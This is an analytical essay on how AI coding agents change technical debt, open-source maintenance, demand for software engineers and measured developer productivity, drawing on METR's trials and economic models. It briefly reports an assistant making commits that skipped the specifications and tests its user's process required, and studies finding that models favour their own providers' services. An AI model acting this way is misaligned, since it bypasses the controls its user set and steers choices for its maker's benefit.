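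The chore can also grow. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application at the University of St. Gallen, which Weber built with an AI assistant without writing any code by hand. Each screen repeated the scoring rules, and she asked the assistant about moving them into a separate module. It advised against this as over-engineering, and she took the advice. The same afternoon she added a second way of grading. The new rules had to go into each screen's copy, the copies soon no longer matched, and some fifteen screens gave wrong or empty results without warning. While there was only one way of grading, the duplication had caused no visible problems, so an estimate of h that morning would have been close to zero.

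Weber had felt the push to reform the process but followed the assistant's advice instead. This failure differs from the one Cantrill describes and is in one respect worse, because it can also happen to programmers who still dislike repetition. However, this is only one episode in one project.

### Who decides and who complains

In the table's last two rows, the programmer spends 1 hour a month and her colleagues spend 2 hours checking what her agent produces. Reform would take 60 hours and save 72 in total, but only 24 of those would be hers. If the choice is hers and the review time doesn't count against her, she will leave things as they are. The split is realistic, since *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that the extra review and rework fell on a project's experienced developers.

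Managers can cause the same problem. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, interviewed people who develop software, from junior programmers to chief information officers. The developers admitted that they often "sneak in" repairs during other maintenance, because their leaders rarely approve time for reducing technical debt. Most organisations spend less than 20% of their technology budget on it. In the researchers' economic model, a company that adopts AI without building such repairs into everyday work improves briefly, but its growing debt later outweighs the gain. Developers whose managers rarely approve time for repairs can get it only by complaining, and they will complain less about a chore that now takes them an hour.

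The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how an alternative can help a bad service survive. Unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. His example was Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. Losing their fares didn't worry the railway's managers, who could count on public money.

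Hirschman was writing about people who leave, so applying his idea to people who stay and work around a fault extends it. The problem he described is worse in their case. A customer who leaves at least takes her money with her, but a programmer whose agent writes around the 29 February failure goes on downloading the date package. Its maintainer sees what looks like a satisfied user and gets no bug report. The agent could just as easily file one, which would make voice easier than it has ever been. But the programmer would have to know about the fault, or have told the agent to report what it finds, and the maintainer would have to find time to read the report.

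The argument that AI keeps wasteful processes alive fits needless forms better than it fits code. In *Escape Velocity*, the management writer Jurgen Appelo argues that pointless office work used to have natural limits, because people cost money and get fed up, and some of them blow the whistle. Software agents that fill in supplier forms and compliance reports have no such limits. A UK government team is more hopeful about similar agents in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*. The agents could do the work of learning about a public service and complying with its rules, which might also help people who now miss out because they can't manage the paperwork.

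Both could be right about the same form. A person who can't cope with it is better off when an agent fills it in, but the agent reduces only h. Getting rid of the form takes someone with the authority to drop it, and perhaps a change in the law, and cheap code doesn't reduce that part of R. Clean-ups inside a program are different, because much of their cost is the cost of writing code. The claim that AI keeps waste alive is therefore strongest for procedures and for interfaces that belong to someone else, and weaker for a company's own code. For those procedures and outside interfaces, *GreenZ* (2026), a design framework, sensibly recommends asking whether better defaults or a clearer layout would remove the need for AI before adding it to a system.

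### Agents also make clean-ups cheap

Simon Willison's *AI should help us produce better code* gives the best reply for code that a team controls. Many clean-ups are simple but slow, so teams work around the problem instead. For example, a team that early on called something "teams" when it should have been "groups" may change only the label that users see, because renaming it everywhere would take too long. If an interface misses an important case and fixing it would mean edits in dozens of places, the team may add a second, almost identical interface. Willison gives such jobs to an agent that works in the background, then reads the resulting pull request and discards it if it is bad. He thinks these jobs now take so little effort that teams need not tolerate even minor flaws. In the table's terms, R falls to 15 or less and reform is worthwhile again.

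Cantrill agrees that AI can help with technical debt, provided people use it to simplify the system. Weber did this with her fifteen broken screens. That same night, she and the assistant moved the scattered scoring rules into a single module, using the existing tests to catch new errors.

AI has also cut the time or cost of some larger jobs. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports Google's estimate that AI halved the total time needed to change the identifying numbers in its advertising systems from 32 to 64 bits, which it had to do before the numbers ran out. Google also moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing framework in three months, and programmers accepted about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, used an agent to move 12 features of a company's business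 system from Visual Basic 6, a language of the 1990s, to a modern one. The low-level features cost $1.66 in AI use and the high-level ones $10.28.

Those dollar figures don't include the time people spend checking the result, and at Google human review was the main bottleneck in the test-file migration. R is made up of writing and checking, and agents have cut the writing far more than the checking. If AI halves R but cuts the chore by four fifths, the third row of the table applies and the programmer still leaves the waste alone. Google's halving is one company's estimate for one kind of migration, so R may fall by a different amount elsewhere. It probably falls much further for a mechanical rename with good tests.

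How much checking people still have to do depends on how often the agent gets everything right. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested agents on migrations of whole software projects. As of August 2026, among 340 attempts in which the agent actually migrated the code, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Agents scored 31.4 on replacing a project's build tools and 5.6 on rewriting it in another language. After an almost correct migration, someone may still have to find the last fault in code they didn't write, which can take longer than all the other work. Agents are improving quickly, so these scores will become outdated.

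One case suggests how far R could fall. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent remove the assumption, spread across 189 files of a 717,000-line program, that an on-screen panel stays open while an AI request is running. He had judged the change practically impossible to make in small steps. The agent wrote a specification, checked it against the code in 14 rounds, made the change, and then checked the code against the specification in 17 more. No person reviewed the code. Abenhaïm reports that the change worked, but the program was his company's, and he himself judged both how hard the job was and whether it had succeeded.

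Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026) give a formal version of the reply in *Strategic Technical Debt*. They model a start-up that can build a product carefully or take a shortcut and clean up later. It pays for the clean-up only if the product succeeds, so a shortcut can be a good bet when the project is uncertain. They expect AI to make careful building relatively more attractive, because the shortcut no longer saves much, and to bring clean-ups forward, because they cost less. They also expect debt to pile up faster, much of it in shortcuts that nobody has examined closely enough to say whether they are harmless. The paper has no data, and its prediction about careful building holds only if clean-ups stay relatively expensive. They may well do so if people have to understand the code before cleaning it up. If AI instead cuts the cost of careful building, shortcuts and clean-ups by the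 same proportion, along with the value of any parts the start-up could reuse, the model's choice between careful building and a shortcut stays the same.

Even when AI makes clean-ups easy, someone has to ask for them. In *Failing Faster*, Dave Thomas, who co-wrote the book that gave "don't repeat yourself" its name, describes building a drawing program with AI until special cases had made it hard to change. The troubled projects that used to hire him as a consultant had taken 18 months or more to reach the same state, and he took 18 hours over five evenings. He blames his own lack of discipline, not the AI. His story also weakens the idea that AI hides the difficulty of working with messy code, since he ran into it within a week. A programmer who runs into this difficulty that soon, while she still remembers what she built, may be more willing to clean up than a team that does so after a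 year and a half.

### Where the tedium grows

AI makes more work for people who review other people's code. Suppose a maintainer spends 2 hours a month on poor pull requests, and she could end the problem by spending 60 hours changing how the project accepts contributions. Over 24 months the change would save only 48 hours, so she puts up with the poor pull requests. If AI raises the load to 6 hours a month, the change would save 144 hours, so she makes it. She does the extra reviewing herself and also decides whether to make the change, so nothing weakens her incentive to act. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of SQLite, a widely used database, now state that they don't accept code written by agents.

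Weber made a similar change in a few days. On the day the screens broke, her assistant made a series of changes without the specifications and tests her process required. Only 5 of that day's 39 code commits had a specification. She then blocked the assistant from writing directly to the main version of the program, so every change had to go through a pull request. Of the next 27 code changes, 22 had a specification and 26 had a test. Ronacher and Poncela likewise use automatic checks that reject an agent's code if it gives two functions the same name or builds its own input box when the shared one would do. The agent then has to look for existing code, which people used to do because writing new code was tedious.

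## The case that AI relieves maintainers and keeps engineers in demand

Weber's rules and SQLite's ban both exist because people are still responsible for code that an agent can write in minutes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that responsibility to keep software engineers employed. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they argue that AI speeds up only the middle part of the job and that people will want much more software once it costs less. Some maintainers are also optimistic because users who once only complained can now send a fix, and because agents tend to choose software they can inspect, run and change.

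### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich with three layers. Deciding means framing the problem and specifying what to build, executing means designing and writing it, and delivering means testing the result, fitting it into surrounding systems, maintaining it and answering for it. Engineers move back and forth between the layers, and all three require them to understand the code, the business and its surroundings. For the 29 February bug, someone has to decide whether a yearly delivery that began on that date falls on 28 February or 1 March in a non-leap year. Changing the function is execution, and delivery includes finding out which other programs relied on the old result.

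Even before AI, writing code often took up less than half of an engineer's day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. They also cite logs that open-source developers volunteered from their work with agents, in which requests to explain existing code (19%) outnumbered requests to write new code (13%).

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from line completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the 30% rise in releases with an eightfold rise in lines of code. The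 eightfold rise came from agents that work alongside a programmer, which raised releases by only 20%, so the paper supports their point a little better than they claim.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly extra code makes up for scarce human effort. In a simplified version of their model, one stage of the work depends equally on what AI produces, A, and on human effort, H. Its output is

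Y = (½A^k + ½H^k)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/s

Here s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate s at 0.25, so k is −3. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26%. If s were 5, doubling A would raise output by 48%, and further increases in A could raise it without limit.

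Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to remove the limit on what AI can automate. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it that way, so the decision no longer gives a company an edge and people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this because software keeps growing more complex. They also argue that a company can't safely ship important code that nobody understands while AI remains unreliable. Even if AI became reliable, a society could still choose to hold people accountable through law, liability and professional norms. They expect engineers to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

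Demirer attributes more of the bottleneck to what AI can't yet do. MIT Sloan, his university's business school, quotes him as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. He also writes in his paper that better models may produce code that needs less review. The 0.25 therefore describes the tools of 2022 to 2026 and may rise. People would still be accountable for software if models improved, but that doesn't protect any particular number of jobs. A law can require a named person to answer for a program without setting how many hours they spend on it or how many other programs they answer for. If AI lets one engineer do the work of several, the number employed depends on how much software work there is.

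### When cheaper software means more work

Whether AI keeps software engineers in demand depends on how much more software buyers order when it costs less to build. If AI halves the time each feature takes, total work rises only if orders more than double. Suppose a company orders 10 features a year and each takes its engineers 10 days, for a total of 100 days of work. If AI cuts the time to 5 days per feature, 15 features would take 75 days, 20 would take 100, and 25 would take 125.

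Economists call this responsiveness the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e stays constant and the cost falls to a fraction c of its old level, total work changes by a factor of c^(1−e), so it grows when e is above 1. If the cost halves, an elasticity of 1.5 means 41% more work, and an elasticity of 0.5 means 29% less.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that demand for software is highly elastic. The number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions while programming became far more efficient, and a modern car contains about 100 million lines of code. By contrast, farm jobs declined as farming became more efficient, because people can eat only so much. The Jevons paradox is the general pattern in which using something more efficiently raises total consumption of it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), it extends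 to jobs only if demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people doing the work. Demirer's estimate supports the second condition for now. Whether demand will grow more than costs fall is an empirical question that productivity gains alone can't settle, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026).

If deciding what to build and delivering it take as long as before, the cost of a finished feature can't fall very far. Suppose 4 of the 10 days went on writing code and AI eliminates them. A feature then takes 6 days, and the company has to order two thirds more features to keep its engineers as busy as they were. With an elasticity of 1.5, work grows by 29% instead of 41%. The time spent deciding and delivering protects engineers from a collapse in work, but it also limits how much their work can grow.

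Demirer and colleagues looked for that boom in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and Chrome's, but total use of new applications in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that phone apps compete for limited attention, whereas companies still have many manual procedures that software could take over. That is plausible, but Demirer's data exclude companies' internal software, so they can't be used to test it.

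The argument also depends on buyers getting the savings. If a software company halves its costs but keeps its prices the same, it sells no more than before and needs fewer engineers. Competition should push prices down, though the company that supplies the AI may keep part of the savings. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most software engineers work at firms whose business isn't software. At those firms, the manager who pays for the features also gets the savings and can order more features or cut the budget.

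New software might also come from people who aren't engineers. A lawyer with an agent may build a better legal tool than an engineer who knows no law. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this happening on a large scale, because people made the same prediction about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL. In their view, the hard part was always making sound decisions and answering for the result, not the syntax. They leave open whether today's engineers will fill the new jobs.

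### Where engineers learn to decide

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that there won't be enough senior engineers within five years, because juniors learn the trade by writing code, the layer of the work that AI is taking over. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that adopting Copilot has already cut large companies' hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, without raising departures.

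Narayanan and Kapoor left differences between junior and senior engineers for a later essay. But these differences pose a serious problem in their own account, where a deep understanding of the system is a precondition for everything else. Perhaps beginners can gain that understanding by supervising agents and asking them to explain code, as the developers in the logs did. They would then have to judge code before they had written much of their own. If that is a worse way to learn, companies will eventually run short of engineers with the deep understanding whose scarcity protects engineers' jobs today.

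Open-source projects depend on the same kind of apprenticeship, which usually starts with a first merged pull request. An agent makes it easier for a newcomer to get that pull request accepted, but they may learn less about the project.

### A fix instead of a complaint

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old open-source library for putting a command-line window inside an app. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He first saw AI-written fixes in other people's copies of his project, where users had covered up the symptoms of deeper bugs. In one copy, somebody had apparently had an agent try to fix every open issue, and none of the results was worth merging.

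Over the past year, AI-written fixes have gone from wrong to roughly right. Maintainers used to answer complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that few users could find their way around an unfamiliar codebase. De Icaza repaired reported bugs himself when he had a free evening. Now the person who hits a bug often sends him a detailed pull request. He values even a flawed one because it shows that a real user cared enough about a real problem to work on it, and he trusts that evidence more than his own wish list.

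Other maintainers saw a similar change in security reports. In April 2026 Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, who said that the AI-made reports his project received had gone from slop to real reports about a month earlier. Bug reports aren't always better, though. Willison also quotes Ronacher, who complained in May about AI-written issues full of confident and often wrong guesses at the cause. Ronacher wants people to report only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. A maintainer can test a proposed fix by running it, but a long, wrong diagnosis makes it harder to find what the user actually saw.

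Whether outside patches save a maintainer time depends on how long she takes to review each one and how many she can merge. Suppose she would need 6 hours to fix a bug herself. If reviewing a patch takes 2 hours and she merges half of them, each merged fix takes 4 hours of review, so the patches save her time. If she merges only one in four, each merged fix takes 8 hours, and writing it herself would be faster. The improvement that de Icaza describes raises the share she can merge. He gives no figures for his own review time or merge rate, so his account doesn't show whether he now spends fewer hours on SwiftTerm or gets more fixes for the same hours.

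He also uses AI to shorten the review. Before reading a patch line by line, he runs it through the review commands in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, which he says find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears, he cleans up the patch and merges it himself. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that conversations in which people reviewed other people's code led to related changes more often than conversations involving AI agents. De Icaza, however, filters the AI's comments before they reach a contributor, unlike an automatic reviewer that posts straight to the project.

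De Icaza's experience doesn't fit the sandwich well, because checking a change for hidden damage belongs to the delivery layer, and he reports that AI now does much of that checking. If AI review keeps improving, it will relieve volunteers by shrinking the layer that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to protect salaried engineers. De Icaza still decides what goes into SwiftTerm, as they would expect, but deciding takes less of his time than tracing faults did.

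De Icaza pays for this reviewing himself. Dries Buytaert, who created the web publishing system Drupal, also pays for his own AI tools. He spends hundreds of dollars a month on them and has put countless hours into learning when to trust them. In *The privilege of AI in Open Source*, he hopes that AI will help people who have the skill to contribute but not the time to learn a codebase. He warns that it could also favour whoever can afford the best models. He wants projects to make cheaper models practical for contributors and to build good AI practices into their own tools. De Icaza's spending benefits SwiftTerm's users and the AI companies he subscribes to. For him, a healthier library is worth the money, but it may not be for a maintainer who has less.

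David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, argues in *Let the agents democratize open source* (2026) that agents finally let people who can't program use the right to change software that open source promised everyone. He accuses projects that refuse AI-assisted contributions of protecting an old guild's privileges. He is right that agents let more people use this right, but an open-source licence has never entitled users to a stranger's time for review, which is what projects are rationing.

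Agents also make it easier to keep a fix private. De Icaza's team sent a small, tested repair to Godot, a large open-source game engine, and disclosed that it had used AI. The project rejected it under its rules. The team has 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of Godot and can keep them there without slowing down, because AI has made maintaining a separate copy trivial. Companies used to send changes back partly to avoid the work of maintaining a private copy. If that work disappears, fewer fixes may reach the shared project, even where maintainers would welcome them.

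### What agents install

In *Friction, abstraction and verification*, Buytaert also argues that agents favour open source. He says an agent has limited time, permissions and tokens (the units of text a model processes), and tends to take the route to a working result that needs the least of them. Commercial vendors often require a sign-up, a credit card or a sales call, and these stop an agent unless a determined person helps it past them. With open source, the agent can read, run and change the code without anyone's permission.

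He thinks this advantage will go mainly to projects that make it easy to get the software running, work out what to do next, and check that it worked. He doesn't expect the advantage to last forever, because vendors are adding free tiers and interfaces designed for agents.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* provides a partial test. Amplifying, which sells such benchmarks to toolmakers, gave Claude Code requests like "add caching" in four starter projects without naming any tool. With Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the agent wrote its own code in 21.4% of 761 choices, compared with 11% for a model two generations older. In one case it built its own login system because Supabase, a service that handles logins, requires an account that only a person can create. This is the friction Buytaert describes, but here the agent passed over Supabase without choosing another project in its place.

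Code that agents write themselves also competes with open-source software. For caching (storing results for quick reuse), the older model never wrote its own code and often chose Redis, a data store that anyone can download and run. Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 57% of cases, though it always left a note naming Redis as the later replacement. The open-source database PostgreSQL remained the favourite in its category. Two commercial services, GitHub Actions for automated testing and release and Stripe for payments, also remained favourites and were chosen every time in their categories. Whether a tool is open source seems to matter less than whether an agent can easily write a substitute.

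Agents seldom add new packages to established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Nearly 30% loaded a library, drawing on 3,988 different outside packages, but only 1.3% added a new one to the project. Twist and Zhang suspect this is partly because agents have trouble installing packages. Buytaert's advantage would therefore matter mostly when somebody starts a new project.

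An agent's choice of tool can depend on the company behind its model as well as on which tool is easiest to use. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models 20 kinds of task that needed an outside service. Six of the ten models with ties to a service provider favoured that provider significantly more than the three independent models did, and the gap reached 39.2 percentage points when a model worked as an agent. The test compared large providers' services with one another, so it doesn't measure how often models choose those services over open-source tools.

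Even where agents spread open-source software, the benefit to its maker depends on what the maker can sell. Buytaert co-founded Acquia, which sells hosting for Drupal sites, so a site an agent builds with Drupal may become a customer. The maintainer of the free date package has nothing to sell, and her package could gain downloads without the engagement that Koren and colleagues worry about losing. When an agent can't install it, the agent tries something else, which Buytaert calls "silent rejection", and she never hears about the failure.

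## Does AI make experienced maintainers faster?

De Icaza says that AI review saves him hours of tracing faults, but he hasn't timed himself with and without it, and programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a widely cited experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI but believed afterward that it had sped them up. The tools in that experiment are now far out of date. A second experiment with better tools had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

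### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

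Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which can all rise with AI even if no more work gets done. METR instead fixed the tasks first and then timed them. Each developer listed real bugs, features and other jobs from the project, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked for that task or none. When allowed AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers recorded their screens, sent the finished work through the project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent before and after that review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

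The researchers wanted the percentage change in time, S:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive S means that AI made the work slower. Some tasks are harder than others, so they estimated S with a regression that takes account of how long the developer had expected each task to take:

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

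The change in time, S, is then e^b − 1. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and S was estimated at 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. By this estimate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, with an interval from 2 hours 2 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes. The trial is therefore fair evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't measure the size precisely.

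Nobody expected this. The table applies each group's estimate to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

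The developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They were wrong only about how AI affected those times, and their view barely changed after several months of using it.

### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown against interviews, surveys and screen recordings, and judged five likely. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have kept them using it even where it slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Several said AI did worse in large, complicated codebases like theirs. AI was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9%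 of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge of how things are done in a project.

Nine explanations for the slowdown remained open. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, although those who used it as they normally would slowed down about as much. Some found working with AI less effort, so they may have accepted working more slowly. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, so some of the extra time may have gone into larger changes. The other six were the choice of tasks, the order in which people did them, the quality of first drafts, time spent waiting for the AI, and developers' skill in using the tools and in prompting them. The researchers found evidence against six more explanations, including cheating, unfamiliar editors and outdated models. For example, developers who used a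 similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. But the trial was too small to test so many explanations one by one.

Domenic Denicola, who took part, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript so programmers can test web pages without opening a browser. Over five weeks of weekends he completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Two of the nine took much longer than he forecast. A speed problem took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and a batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. He doesn't treat these as proof that AI slowed him down, since he misjudged tasks without AI too, in both directions. The agent didn't follow jsdom's conventions even with dozens of examples in neighbouring folders, and one model produced arguments for a constant that the web standard doesn't contain. Repetitive work was more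 fun with AI, because he could treat it as a game of getting the agent to do everything, but he doesn't think it went faster. He doubts that his inexperience with agents explains much, and he would now run several agents at once and review their work in turn.

One maintainer in the trial has mostly answered other people's pull requests in recent years. The study gave him a chance to set them aside and write code himself, so the month it measured was unusual for him. So even for the maintainers who took part, the 19% slowdown applies only to writing their own changes, in code they knew well, with the tools of spring 2025.

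### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, for a total of 57. The trial covered more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. Many of the new projects were smaller and younger than those in the first trial. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

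METR (2026) estimates a change in time of −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The minus sign refers to time, so a two-hour task would take the returning developers about 98 minutes. People also cite the figure as a proven gain, which the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against. Both intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't compare the same people, because six of the original 16 are missing from the second figure.

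METR's main concern is that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Others were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. Lower pay probably also discouraged some developers from taking part, although developers interviewed by METR mainly cited higher expectations of AI.

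METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much faster. Two of the smaller problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the task had taken them. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

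### How held-back tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes without AI. AI saves her 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other four. The table shows what a trial would measure, depending on which tasks she includes.

| Tasks she enters | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | −27% |
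| Eight, holding back two of the best four | 800 | 650 | −19% |
| Six, holding back all of the best four | 600 | 570 | −5% |

The coin toss is fair in every row, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on the tasks she never entered. METR's adjustment for difficulty doesn't help, because all ten tasks would take equally long without AI. The same problem arises when developers decline to take part. If AI halves the working time of three developers in ten and saves the other seven 5%, the average saving is 18.5%, but a trial without those three measures only 5%.

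How far selection could lower the measured saving depends on how many tasks developers held back and how long those tasks were. If they held back a fifth of their tasks, those tasks were no longer than the rest, and the ones they entered took 4% less time with AI, the true saving would be at most about 23%, even if AI did the missing tasks instantly. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing tasks may be much longer than the others. One participant said he avoided entering tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but 2 with AI. If he does eight ordinary two-hour tasks with a 4% saving and one such 20-hour task, AI cuts his total from 36 hours to 17.4, a saving of 52%.

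All this assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt it, because those developers were wrong about whether AI helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines this using the data METR released from the second trial. AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So the forecasts do seem to carry some information about where AI helps, although they greatly overstate how much time it saves. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

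TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing work by assuming that half of it was missing and that AI would have helped there about as much as in the best cases on record. This gave a 20% time saving, which TFD presents as an illustration of how much selection could matter, not as a best guess. The 12% figure is also weaker than it looks, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it made the two groups differ more. TFD reports no intervals, and in a group of 57 developers, some would look exceptional by chance alone.

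### Speed and value

If the developer would never have done the 20-hour job by hand, AI hasn't saved him 18 hours on it. In his 17.4 hours he could have done 8.7 ordinary tasks without AI. With AI he does eight, plus the big job. That makes him about 2.1 times as fast whatever the big job is worth, but the value of his work rises by only 4% if the job is worth the same to the project as one ordinary task, and roughly doubles if it is worth ten.

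METR (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on the value of work in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three wordings the question used. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people take on jobs that AI makes quick but that don't matter much, such as building a dashboard for data that someone could have read in a table.

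METR doubts that people can answer such questions well. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. The researchers could check the published work of two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, a month in which the trial's developers were, on average, slower with AI. The groups and questions differ, but the trial's participants also overestimated the gain from AI.

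The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a speedup, since the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work. It does suggest why so many people refused a trial that paid $50 an hour. People who refuse to give up the tools may value them more for making work easier and more pleasant than for making it faster.

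### Newer models, longer tasks

METR's other measurements show how much the tools have changed since the first trial. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

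p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the horizon and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's chart of time horizons in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and in the original chart the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. At that pace, it would have grown about 19-fold between the end of the first trial, in June 2025, and November 2026. Of the five likely causes of the slowdown, low reliability has surely eased most, and trouble with large codebases has probably eased too. The developers' familiarity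 with their own projects hasn't changed, but it matters less when an agent can finish the job while the developer does something else.

The growth in horizons since the first trial is better established than the length of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. A horizon measured at 20 hours could then be anywhere between about 9 and 46 hours.

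A bigger problem with predicting a maintainer's day from these figures is that AI appears to perform much worse on real jobs than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with the figures OpenAI and Google report for AI's work on their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those companies' research tasks differ from open-source maintenance, and the comparison uses projected horizons, but the method alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

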